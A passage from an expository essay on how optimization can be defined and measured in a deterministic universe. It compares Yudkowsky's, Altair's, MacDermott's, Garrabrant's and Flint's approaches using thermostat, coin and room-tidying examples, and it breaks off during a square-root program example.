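# Defining optimization in a deterministic universe

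## Deterministic laws and the three places where uncertainty can enter

In research on the foundations of agency, optimization means a process that steers the state of a system toward some outcomes rather than others. This is broader than the numerical search for the minimum of a function. Alex Altair's examples in *Draft introduction to optimization* include biological evolution, feedback loops, a person repairing a tractor, and space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater. Altair distinguishes optimization from agency. An agent has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain, while an optimizing process only has to move the state up some ranking. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, says in its reference page *Optimization* that optimization steers the future into a smaller region of the possible states. The group acknowledges in *Defining optimization*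 that no formal definition is generally accepted.

Most attempts to define optimization start from improbability, and they usually build on Eliezer Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay *Measuring optimization power* (2008). Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes and asks how likely a result at least as good as the actual one would have been without optimization. The less likely such a result, the more optimization the actual outcome took. One exception is Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines optimization in terms of systems that tend toward a predictable target configuration from a wide range of starting points.

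Improbability is awkward to rely on in a deterministic universe, where the laws allow only one continuation of any given state. Altair points out that if the system arrived at a certain state, then in some sense that state had probability 1, and the process did not overcome any improbability.

A version of this worry came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Programmers had written a checkers program that plays provably correct moves from the opening position, and commenters argued over whether a program that runs as deterministically as water flowing downhill optimizes at all. At least one insisted that it is the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers and that its determinism is irrelevant. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't explain where the improbability is supposed to come from.

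J Bostock set out the task explicitly in a LessWrong post of July 2022, which asked for a definition of optimization that makes no reference to four things:

- a "null" action, or the nonexistence of the optimizer, because such notions are usually ill-defined and different choices of null action give different answers;
- repeated action, because something that acts only once should still be able to count as an optimizer;
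- uncertainty, because the definition should work in a fully deterministic universe;
- absolute time, meaning any appeal to "the state of the universe at time t", which Bostock expected to be the hardest to remove.

Bostock's own first attempt got rid of the null action and of repetition, but had to bring probability distributions back in, with some regret.

### States, rules and orderings

A deterministic dynamical system is a set of states with a rule that gives each state exactly one successor. A state describes the whole system at one moment, and a trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* adds that the rule may give two different states the same successor. Trajectories can therefore merge but never split.

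Determinism as a claim about the world has the same form. In *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hoefer calls the world deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes what happens afterward. Physicists have not settled whether our universe is deterministic. Hoefer notes that even quantum mechanics, which most people consider the main counterexample, has fully deterministic interpretations. We can work on defining optimization without settling this question, because a checkers program or a simulated thermostat follows a deterministic rule by construction, and people want to say that some such systems optimize.

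A state ordering ranks states from worse to better by some criterion. Any two states must be comparable and ties may occur, but the ranking does not show how much better one state is than another. It also does not have to express anybody's preference. For the probes in the crater, the criterion is height, and the lowest point ranks best.

A rule and an ordering are enough for one kind of definition of optimization. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that we can easily tell whether a trajectory goes up an ordering without using probability. Comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure over the states.

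The bare notion is also very easy to satisfy, because someone can take any trajectory, rank its final state highest, and declare the process a complete success. Dovetail does not regard this as a serious threat to the project, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

### Distributions and entropy

A probability distribution over states assigns each state a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A deterministic rule carries a distribution forward without adding any randomness. The new weight of a state y is the sum of the old weights of all the states whose successor is y:

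p_next(y) = Σ p(x), summed over every x that the rule sends to y.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify which state the system is in, given the distribution: H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). In *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair connects entropy to optimization because it measures how unlikely a condition is, and therefore how hard one would have to work against nature to bring it about.

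A system with four states shows how these fit together. Its rule sends A and B to C, and C and D to D. If each state starts with a weight of 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the state. After one step, C and D each have a weight of 1/2, and the entropy is 1 bit. After two steps, all the weight is on D and the entropy is zero. On this description, the system has removed 2 bits of entropy.

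Now suppose that the system started in A and the person measuring knows it. The right distribution is then a point mass, which puts all its probability on one state. The rule moves the system from A to C to D, exactly as before, but the entropy is zero at every step, so there is none to remove.

This holds for deterministic rules in general. They always map a point mass to another point mass, so entropy never falls for someone who knows the starting state completely. A measure based on surprise also gives zero, because the final state has probability 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. A nonzero result requires a distribution that includes possibilities other than what actually happens.

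### Chance, imposed prior and credence

A wider distribution can have three quite different origins, and determinism rules out only one of them.

Chance is randomness in the laws themselves. Suppose the laws give an atom an even probability of decaying within the hour, and no further fact about the atom determines whether it will. That probability is a feature of the world, and would remain even after an observer had learned everything there is to learn. A deterministic universe has no chance in this sense. In *Deterministic Chance?*, Jonathan Schaffer argues that only a function whose values are all zero or one can play the role of chance in such a universe. He argues from the connections that chance is supposed to have with credence, possibility, time, laws and causation.

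Some philosophers disagree and hold that deterministic worlds can have genuine chances strictly between 0 and 1. Luke Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* defends this view, arguing that sciences above fundamental physics have their own probabilistic laws. Hoefer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view that the laws of nature are the best summary of the patterns in the world's history. Such a summary might contain both exact rules and stable statistical regularities.

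Even if Glynn is right, the actual result is still inevitable, because the exact state of the room has only one successor. These chances belong to a coarser description, such as "a room at about 15 degrees", where they might give someone a principled reason to prefer one distribution to another.

An imposed prior is a probability distribution over states that comes from the person measuring, not from the laws. Altair relies on this to answer the probability-1 objection. When a coin lands heads, nobody concludes that heads had probability 1 all along and that the earlier 50% was infinitely wrong. The 50% described a state of information. Likewise, a distribution over the states of a deterministic system describes somebody's uncertainty, and the choice of distribution depends on what that person wants to measure. Someone who knows nothing can treat all states as equally likely, while someone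 who knows a little can use the highest-entropy distribution consistent with that knowledge.

The answer is coherent and compatible with determinism. Its drawback is that the amount of optimization depends on the measurer as well as the system. In the four-state example, the same system had either 2 bits of optimization or none.

Credence is a degree of belief held by, or attributed to, a system inside the universe. Such a system will still be uncertain about many things if the universe is deterministic, because determinism does not guarantee predictability. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position and was uncertain of nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, later mathematical work showed that no intelligence embedded in a world remotely like ours could have enough computing power to predict that world's future. In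 chaotic systems, even a small part of the world may be impossible to predict over a short period.

Credence and an imposed prior are easy to confuse, since both are forms of ignorance. Altair warns in a footnote that the prior represents what the measurer thinks the probabilities are, and has nothing to do with what the optimizing process "thinks". The measurer's prior and the process's credence can differ in either direction.

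Suppose an engineer knows that a room starts at exactly 15 degrees, so her prior is a point mass. The room's controller keeps a table of weights over the possible temperatures, but its sensor can only detect whether the temperature is below 20, so its credence is spread over everything below 20. The table is stored in memory as part of the system's state, and the rule updates it as deterministically as it updates the temperature. Now suppose another building has a simple thermostat with nothing that counts as a belief, and a visitor who knows nothing about the room except the season. The visitor's prior is wide, and the thermostat has no credence.

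### Two thermostats with one history

A small model shows what is left to work with once chance has gone. The temperature of a room changes by the rule

T(next) = T + a,

where a is the action of a device on the wall. One room has a feedback thermostat, which reads the temperature and sets a = −0.1(T − 25). At each step it closes a tenth of the gap to 25 degrees. The other room has a playback device, which has no thermometer. It replays a recording of the actions that the feedback thermostat took on a run from 15 degrees: 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on.

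If the feedback room starts at 15 degrees, its temperature after n steps is 25 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 21.5 after ten steps. The playback room goes through the same temperatures because it starts at the same temperature and receives the same actions. If both rooms start one degree higher, their temperatures begin to differ at the first step.

| Step | Either room, from 15 | Feedback room, from 16 | Playback room, from 16 |
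|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 16.00 | 16.90 | 17.00 |
| 2 | 16.90 | 17.71 | 17.90 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 19.69 | 20.10 |
| 10 | 21.51 | 21.86 | 22.51 |

The feedback thermostat responds to the warmer start by heating less. Each step multiplies the extra degree by 0.9, so after ten steps about 0.35 degrees remain. The playback device heats exactly as before, so the extra degree is still there at the end.

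Most people would say that the feedback thermostat steers its room and that the playback device does not. But if both rooms start at 15 degrees, their histories contain the same temperatures and the same actions in the same order, so any definition that takes only this history as input must classify both the same way. If the criterion is closeness to 25 degrees, both trajectories move up the ordering, from 10 degrees away to about 3.5. Adding a prior over final temperatures does not distinguish them either, since both rooms end at the same temperature and receive the same score.

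A baseline, meaning what would have happened without the optimizing process, doesn't distinguish the two devices either. If the baseline is a device that does nothing, the room stays at 15 degrees, and each device has brought it 6.5 degrees closer to the target. If the baseline is a heater stuck on its first setting of +1, the room reaches exactly 25 degrees after ten steps, and each device has left it 3.5 degrees further from the target. The result also depends on which baseline is chosen, which is the problem Bostock saw with null actions.

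The full histories do differ, since one wall has a thermometer and the other has a recording that a feedback thermostat originally produced. The recording's origin is not essential, because a random process could have produced the same ten numbers by luck. The thermometer matters only because of what it does at other temperatures. If it were wired to nothing, it would be just another object in the room. Using the machinery as evidence of steering therefore requires asking what the device would have done if the room had been warmer.

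Answering that question requires no probabilities. The figures of 0.35 and 1 come from the rule and a second starting state, without weighting that state by its likelihood. Bostock later built a measure, Op, on a comparison of this kind. The comparison does require a start at 16 degrees, which never occurs in a universe where the room began at 15. The rule still gives that state a successor, but whether this makes the comparison a fact about the universe or a choice by the person measuring depends on the status of counterfactuals.

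## Measuring an outcome by its rarity under a chosen distribution

Telling the two thermostats apart took a second starting state. The best-known measure of optimization needs only one outcome, provided that someone supplies a state ordering and a prior. In Yudkowsky's *Measuring optimization power*, the optimization power behind an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome that ranks at least as high as x).

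P is a prior that describes how likely the outcomes would be without optimization. If all outcomes are equally likely, we can calculate probabilities by counting outcomes. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and reaching an outcome that only one in a million would match or beat takes 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been at least as good.

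The formula adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as x because the probability of x alone would be misleading. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, yet most sequences are not remarkable by any criterion. Someone could still claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that naming a goal is justified only if it shortens the description of later observations. Attributing a goal to a coin that always lands heads fails this test, since "it always wants to land heads" predicts no more than "it always lands heads".

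Yudkowsky says it makes sense to talk about optimization when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take. He presents this as a criterion about what we know, not about physics. A mind that could follow every step in a human brain might not need to describe the human as pursuing anything.

He also treats the bits as evidence. If an outcome would be very surprising without an optimizer, its occurrence suggests that there is one. A commenter on *Measuring optimization power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome worth 10. A random outcome would be that good only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would never produce this one, so the observation is evidence against an optimizer. The bits only measure how unlikely such an outcome is without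 an optimizer, so to infer one we also need to know how likely an optimizer would be to produce it.

### Rarity, quality and effort

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong asked what exactly "a million random tries" means and objected that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A machine's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reply was that this reflects the problem rather than the machine. If half of all solutions score at least 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

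An outcome's rarity also doesn't measure how hard it is to produce. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although most programmers would find this task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that people immediately see a short program for the first task. A search that could only try random outputs and test them would find the song first.

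The measure therefore does not depend on how the outcome came about, which helps in a deterministic universe. A checkers program that follows fixed rules can still achieve many bits, because it is compared with random moves and not with other things it might have done. The choice of random moves as the comparison still needs to be justified.

### Absolute and relative optimization

Altair adapts Yudkowsky's measure to deterministic dynamical systems. For each state x, he adds up the prior over all the states that rank at least as high:

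p_x = Σ p(y), summed over every y that ranks at least as high as x.

The absolute optimization of x is then log₂(1/p_x). This is a property of one state and describes how far up the ordering it is. To describe a change, Altair takes the difference between two states. The relative optimization from x to y is

Ω(y|x) = log₂(1/p_y) − log₂(1/p_x) = log₂(p_x / p_y).

It is zero if the state does not change or moves to a tied state, positive if the state rises, and negative if the state falls. These properties assume the same prior at both times and can fail if the prior changes between time steps, which Altair allows.

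His first example has eight equally likely states, ranked from x₀ at the bottom to x₇ at the top.

| State | Share of states at least as good | Absolute optimization (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 8/8 | 0 |
| x₁ | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| x₂ | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| x₃ | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| x₄ | 4/8 | 1 |
| x₅ | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| x₆ | 2/8 | 2 |
| x₇ | 1/8 | 3 |

Moving from x₀ to x₁ gives 0.19 bits, while moving from x₆ to x₇ gives a full bit. The last step gives more because it halves the remaining share of states, while the first step removes only an eighth of it. The ordering alone does not make the last step larger than the first.

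Even a randomly chosen state has, on average, about 1.1 bits of absolute optimization. Altair finds this slightly odd, and compares absolute optimization to voltage, where the zero point is a convention and only differences matter.

The measure also works for continuous states. If the states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the prior is uniform, each number has probability zero, but the range at or above it usually has positive probability, so the number of bits is finite. Only the best number gives infinitely many bits, which Altair accepts because hitting that exact point would be infinitely surprising.

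### Three coins and three priors

Altair's second example ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads, so the three results with one head tie, and so do the three with two heads. With fair coins, each of the eight results has probability 1/8. Three heads are worth 3 bits, while two heads are worth only 1 bit because half of all results have at least two heads.

Now change the prior and leave everything else alone.

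| Heads | Bits if heads has probability 0.5 | Bits if 0.9 | Bits if 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.001 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 5.16 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.46 | 9.97 |

If heads has probability 0.9, three heads have probability 0.729 and measure −log₂ 0.729, or about 0.46 bits. If heads has probability 0.1, the same three heads measure almost 10 bits.

Suppose a machine turns over one tail at each step, so that the coins go from TTT to HTT, then HHT, then HHH. It achieves 3 bits, 0.46 bits or 9.97 bits, depending on the column, although the machine, the coins and the rule are the same in all three.

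Yudkowsky's instruction to use the probabilities that would hold without optimization does not determine which column is right. All three columns are imposed priors, which summarize either many different tosses or someone's ignorance about a single toss.

### What remains without the prior

Every column does show each step of the machine as an improvement, and this holds in general. If y ranks above x, then p_x is at least as large as p_y, and it is strictly larger if the prior gives any weight to x. In that case, Ω(y|x) is positive as long as p_y is not zero. Anyone who gives every state some weight will therefore agree on whether the state rose.

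They need not agree at all about the amount. If the prior puts a total weight of a on the states from x up to just below y, and a weight of b on y and everything better, then the relative optimization is log₂((a + b)/b), which can be any positive number depending on the choice of a and b.

Comparisons between improvements usually depend on the prior too. In the eight-state example, going from x₀ to x₄ gives 1 bit and going from x₄ to x₇ gives 2. If we instead put a weight of 0.24 on each of the four lowest states and 0.01 on each of the four highest, the first improvement becomes the larger one, at 4.64 bits, while the second still gives 2.

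The one exception is when one rise contains another, because the containing rise is then at least as large under every prior. For example, going from x₁ to x₆ can never give fewer bits than going from x₂ to x₅, because it starts no higher and ends no lower. So the ordering is enough to compare the strength of some rises, but not when neither contains the other. This helps explain why Dovetail expects comparisons between trajectories to need more structure.

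An ordering also doesn't determine which moment to evaluate. Someone who invests for ten years may be worse off for nine of them. We cannot average the ranks over time, because an ordering doesn't define distances between states. We can use the best, worst or median state on the trajectory, or the state at a chosen time, and the choice can change which system ranks higher. Altair prefers to use the later state, regardless of how good the earlier ones were.

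### Counterfactual optimization

Some systems move up an ordering whatever state they start in, so Altair proposes a measure that compares a trajectory with the system's usual behaviour. This measure, counterfactual optimization, is the relative optimization of the actual trajectory minus the average relative optimization after t steps over a set of starting states.

This measure gives an unexpected result for the thermostats when we rank temperatures by closeness to 25 degrees and use a uniform prior over temperatures from 5 to 45. The relative optimization is then the logarithm of the ratio of the initial distance from 25 to the final distance. We run each thermostat for ten steps, starting from 15, 20 and 30 degrees.

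| Start | Feedback thermostat (bits) | Playback device (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.52 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 1.52 | −1.20 |
| Average | 1.52 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactual optimization from 15 | 0 | 0.84 |

The feedback thermostat shrinks any distance from the target temperature to about 35% of its original size. Its run from 15 degrees is therefore exactly as good as its average run, and its counterfactual optimization is zero. The playback device heats by about 6.5 degrees whatever the temperature, which works well in a cool room and badly in a warm one. Its run from 15 degrees is therefore better than its average run, and its counterfactual optimization is 0.84.

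Most people would rank the two devices in the opposite order. The measure detects whether a particular run is exceptional for its system, and a system that works equally well from every starting state has no exceptional runs. In this example, the average that Altair subtracts is more informative than the difference, since the average gives the feedback thermostat the higher score. Calculating the average requires a set of starting states that did not occur and a weight for each.

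### The objection from full knowledge

In May 2023, Matt MacDermott and a co-author published *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of the available measures, on LessWrong. Their version compares a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the action, with the distribution that the action produces. In the comments, Garrett Baker objected to the whole approach. He argued that if bits depend on someone's prior, then learning more about a system should make it less of an optimizer. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to conclude that it does not optimize, and nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

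Altair replied that the prior does not have to include everything a person knows. It describes what we would expect if we believed that no optimization process was present. Someone can be certain that an optimizer is present, predict its result exactly, and still calculate how surprising that result would be without it.

Baker found this unsatisfying. He compared it to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which would not explain what an atom is. Altair responded by separating the measure from the definition. On his view, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering, and the bits only measure how much, just as physical objects have lengths but are not defined as things that have lengths.

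This reply fits the result above, since whether a state rises does not depend on the prior. However, it leaves the definition with very little content, because both thermostats move up the ordering, and so does any trajectory if we choose the ordering after seeing it. People mostly want to know which systems move up an ordering to a degree that needs explaining, and Altair relies on the bits to answer that.

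Another commenter questioned the comparison with length. Length seems to belong to the object, while the number of bits depends on the description someone supplies. If one button brings about the best possible world and another produces a taco, pressing either takes the same effort, but the measure assigns them vastly different amounts of optimization. Conversely, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A prior can reflect this by giving tacos a lower probability in the desert, but only because someone already knew they were harder to get there.

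### The robot that tidies a room

MacDermott did not think that full knowledge removes the bits of optimization. In his example, someone builds a robot to tidy a room. She is almost certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, and gives the tidy outcome a probability of 1/2048 in that case. She puts the robot in, the room becomes tidy, and the robot's optimization power is −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits.

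For MacDermott, the bits measure a difference between the actual world and a counterfactual one, not uncertainty about the robot. Its owner may know exactly what it will do. The number of bits goes up as she becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot. If she thought the chance of it being tidy anyway was one in a million, the number would be 19.9 bits.

The critic of the length comparison still objected that, with all the information about the world, we would know that the robot tidies the room, and there would be no relevant sense in which it might not have. On this view, the counterfactual exists only in the mind of the person measuring. MacDermott answered that this would be an argument against using counterfactuals to define anything, and that anyone who dislikes them can instead set up a messy room, record what happens with the robot, then set up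 the room in the same way and record what happens without it.

We can test both positions by supposing the person measuring knows everything. Her baseline then puts all its probability on one outcome, because she knows what would happen without the robot. There are only three cases.

| Where the baseline puts all its probability | Probability of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The actual outcome, or one tied with it | 1 | 0 |
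| A better outcome | 1 | 0 |
| A worse outcome | 0 | Infinite |

Baker's conclusion follows if the point mass is on the actual outcome, as it would be if full knowledge replaced the prior. It does not follow for MacDermott's baseline, where the point mass is on the untidy room. But the robot no longer scores MacDermott's 11 bits either. If the room would certainly have stayed untidy, a tidy room has probability zero, so the robot scores infinitely many bits. A robot that only straightens one cushion gets the same score, as long as the ordering ranks a straight cushion higher. With full knowledge, the measure only shows whether the outcome was better than the baseline.

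MacDermott remarks that we have to avoid probabilities of zero, which is normal practice when assigning probabilities under uncertainty. But someone who knows a deterministic universe completely would then have to assign a nonzero probability to an outcome they know would not have occurred.

The controlled experiment has the same limitation. If the second room matches the first in every detail, repeating the trial without the robot always gives the same result, so the frequency of tidy rooms is zero or one. To get 11 bits, the experimenter has to vary the setup. She could prepare 2,048 rooms that differ in small ways and find that exactly one becomes tidy without a robot, perhaps because a gust of wind closes a cupboard. The frequency of 1/2048 is a fact about those rooms and requires no uncertainty. But she chose the rooms, and a collection with more open cupboards could have given a different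 number.

So the experiment replaces a distribution over beliefs with a distribution over starting states. This partly answers Baker's objection, because the result no longer depends on what anyone doesn't know, but it still depends on which cases she counts and how often she counts each one.

### Choosing what would have happened

The same critic argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Saying that tacos are rare in deserts, or that rooms rarely tidy themselves, already contains most of what we wanted the measure to tell us about how hard a result is to achieve. The robot shows how much depends on this choice. "Without the robot" could mean several things:

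- The owner leaves the room alone, and it becomes tidy with probability 1/2048. The robot has 11 bits.
- Her flatmate would have tidied the room half the time. The robot has 1 bit.
- Her flatmate would certainly have tidied it. The robot has 0 bits.
- The robot lies switched off in the middle of the floor, where it counts as clutter, so the room cannot be tidy. The robot has infinitely many bits.

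In every case, the robot does the same things and leaves the room in the same state. Bostock ruled out null actions because of this problem. A null action has to leave something in the optimizer's place, and removing the optimizer, switching it off and replacing it are different interventions. Measuring everything relative to another device makes the comparison explicit, but somebody still has to choose that device.

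A bottle cap poses a related problem. Water is far more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap than without one, so the cap scores well when the baseline is "no cap", yet few people would call it an optimizer. A plausible reason is that the cap does nothing to keep the water in if the bottle cracks or someone moves the opening, and comparing the bottle with and without a cap doesn't test those cases.

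In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. The natural baseline is a car that turns at random at each junction. Yudkowsky actually expects to reach the airport, so to construct this baseline he has to forget that the driver is going somewhere while remembering the streets, the car and the traffic. He can do this only if he has already identified the driver as the part of the system whose goal he should ignore. The measure can therefore confirm that a suspected optimizer is strong, but it cannot locate one in a system that nobody has divided into parts.

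The measure also depends on which outcomes count as possible. One commenter in 2023 imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics hold in the first and break in a different way in each of an enormous number of others. Under a uniform prior, anything that ranks the lawful outcome first scores an enormous number of bits without doing anything. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had made a similar point about the principle of least action, which describes the paths of physical objects using a quantity called the action. The path an object takes in nature typically has a lower action than any alternative a person can propose, and the commenter asked whether this makes the principle infinitely intelligent. To avoid such results, the prior must exclude outcomes that the laws forbid. But if we also fix the starting state, deterministic laws allow only one outcome, and the prior is again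 a point mass. A useful prior must therefore take account of the laws while leaving the starting state partly open.

Altair suggests avoiding dependence on anyone's beliefs by looking at the length of a state's shortest description, though he had not finished the mathematics at the time of the discussion.

### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

MacDermott and his co-author wanted a measure that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Such a measure needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as in a temperature scale, so a good measure should not depend on them.

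Their first attempt replaced shares of probability with shares of utility. It uses the fraction of the default expected utility, counted from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the best one contributes two thirds of the total, which gives a score of 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero lowers the minimum from which utility is counted. The best outcome then contributes only about a third of the total, and the score rises to 1.58 bits, even though the added outcome cannot happen.

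Another approach, from John Wentworth, converts a utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Utilities of 0, 1 and 4 give probabilities of 1/19, 2/19 and 16/19. An efficient code for this distribution uses about 4.25 bits for the worst outcome and 3.25 for the middle one, so moving from the worst to the middle saves 1 bit. That move also gains exactly 1 unit of utility, and if we double all the utilities, the saving becomes 2 bits. The number of bits saved always equals the gain in utility.

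In a follow-up in August 2023, they stated their requirements formally. A measure takes a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function over finitely many outcomes. They asked for six properties:

- Small changes in the distributions or the utilities never make the measure jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
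- The measure is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- If an action amounts to a random mixture of two others, its score is the same mixture of their scores.

The last property means we can score individual outcomes and average the scores, just as entropy is the average surprise of individual messages. A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should not simply reproduce expected utility.

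Yudkowsky's measure violates several of these. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. An action that produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher score, 0.79 bits. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of the outcomes, not the distances between their utilities, so this result is not a mistake in the measure.

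The follow-up proves that a measure has all six properties exactly when it equals expected utility on a suitable scale. The default distribution must have an expected utility of zero on that scale, and the unit must depend continuously on the default distribution and the utility function. The simplest case fixes two reference outcomes, x₁ and x₂, with x₁ the better of the two:

(expected utility with the action − expected utility by default) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)).

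This is just a gain in expected utility, measured in units of the difference between x₁ and x₂. The unit could depend on the inputs in more complicated ways, so the theorem does not strictly rule out an interesting measure. The two took the theorem as moderately strong evidence that none exists.

The formula works much better with point masses than Yudkowsky's measure does. If the default outcome has a utility of 0, the actual outcome 1 and the best outcome 4, the score is 1/4 when the default and best outcomes are the references. This score is finite and uses no probabilities. We still need a baseline, and we now need utilities rather than just an ordering of outcomes.

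Using those utilities usually brings probability back. The standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern defines them through choices between lotteries. If the actual outcome is a quarter of the way from default to best, someone would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a lottery with a 1/4 chance of the best outcome and a 3/4 chance of the default. We can avoid probability if the criterion is already a physical quantity. The thermostats bring their rooms 6.5 degrees closer to the target out of a possible 10, which gives a score of 0.65 without a lottery. But this score only measures progress in degrees, and we chose degrees over, say, squared degrees.

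### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the mixture property and keeping the other five. His proposed measure is how much one would have to disturb the default distribution to do at least as well as the action did. If a small disturbance would have been enough, the action involved little optimization, even if it changed a great deal, because change beyond the smallest sufficient disturbance doesn't count.

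To measure disturbance, the proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

Here p is the default distribution. For an action that raises expected utility, Garrabrant's measure is the smallest D(p‖q) over all distributions q with expected utility at least as high as the action's. For an action that lowers expected utility, the follow-up subtracts the smallest disturbance that would restore the original level.

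Suppose again that the default outcome is certain and has a utility of 0, that the action achieves 1, and that the best outcome has 4. Because p is a point mass on the default, the divergence reduces to −log₂ q(default). To minimize it, q must keep as much weight on the default as possible while reaching an expected utility of 1, so all the remaining weight goes on the best outcome. A weight of 1/4 there gives 1/4 × 4 = 1 and leaves 3/4 on the default. The measure is −log₂(3/4), or about 0.42 bits.

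An outcome with a utility of 2 would give 1 bit, and an outcome with a utility of 3 would give 2 bits. To match the best outcome, q must put no weight on the default, which makes the result infinite. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, Garrabrant's can therefore grade improvements between two known outcomes, except at the very top of the scale.

The distribution q, with probability 3/4 on the default and 1/4 on the best outcome, is the same lottery that gave the utilities their meaning. Here it is used to compare outcomes. Nobody runs the lottery or has to be uncertain about its result, so it can be used in a deterministic universe.

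The score depends on the best outcome in the model. If we add an outcome with a utility of 100 that neither the default nor the action can produce, q can reach an expected utility of 1 by moving only 1/100 of the weight to it, and the score falls from 0.42 to about 0.014 bits. We can bring the score as close to zero as we like by adding ever better impossible outcomes. MacDermott and his co-author didn't find the measure obviously weird, but sensitivity to impossible outcomes was one of the things they had wanted to avoid.

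For point masses, the calculation has a simple general form. If the best utility is V, an improvement from u₀ to u₁ gives

log₂((V − u₀)/(V − u₁)).

The bits from successive improvements add up. Going from 0 to 1 gives 0.42 bits and going from 1 to 2 gives 0.58, which sum to the 1 bit given by going directly from 0 to 2. The formula is identical to Altair's relative optimization under a prior that spreads probability evenly over utility up to V. It therefore in effect reintroduces an imposed prior, whose shape now depends on the utility scale.

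In the thermostat rooms, we can set the utility to minus the distance from 25 degrees, so the best possible value is 0. Doing nothing leaves the room 10 degrees away from 25, and either device brings it within 3.49 degrees. Garrabrant's measure therefore gives both devices log₂(10/3.49) = 1.52 bits, the same as the uniform prior over temperatures did, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

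## Convergence from many starting states

The feedback thermostat did better on average in Altair's thermostat comparison because the averages covered several starting temperatures. Flint's definition of optimization also relies on a range of starting states, but its simplest form doesn't weight them.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of states (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin), and keeps doing so despite perturbations. He treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as a single closed system and asks how the whole system evolves. He acknowledges that his definition is very close to that of an attractor in dynamical systems theory.

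If we replace "tends to" with "always does", the definition becomes a statement about a basin B and a target set T:

For every state x in B, there is a number n such that fᵐ(x) is in T for every m ≥ n.

Here fᵐ(x) is the state m steps after x. Every trajectory that starts in B must therefore end up in T and stay there. T must also be smaller than B.

This statement contains no probabilities. In a finite system, we can check it by following each trajectory. Every trajectory in the four-state system from the first section reaches D within two steps, so the statement holds if B contains all four states and T contains only D. It still holds if someone knows that the system started in A, because B and T depend on the rule and not on anyone's information, so Baker's worry that optimization disappears under full knowledge does not apply.

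The statement also distinguishes the two thermostats. Let the target T be the temperatures from 24 to 26 degrees. With the feedback thermostat, every room that starts between 5 and 45 degrees reaches this range within 29 steps and stays there. The playback device adds almost 10 degrees in total whatever the room's temperature, so only rooms that start between 14 and 16 degrees end up in the range. The basin is therefore 40 degrees wide for the feedback thermostat but only 2 degrees wide for the playback device, the same width as the target.

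### A program that finds a square root

Flint's main example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by finding the x that minimizes (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope, which is 4x(x² − 2). At 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After 100 steps the estimate is about 1.29. The program stops when the slope is smaller than 0.00000001, with an estimate very close to 1.41421.

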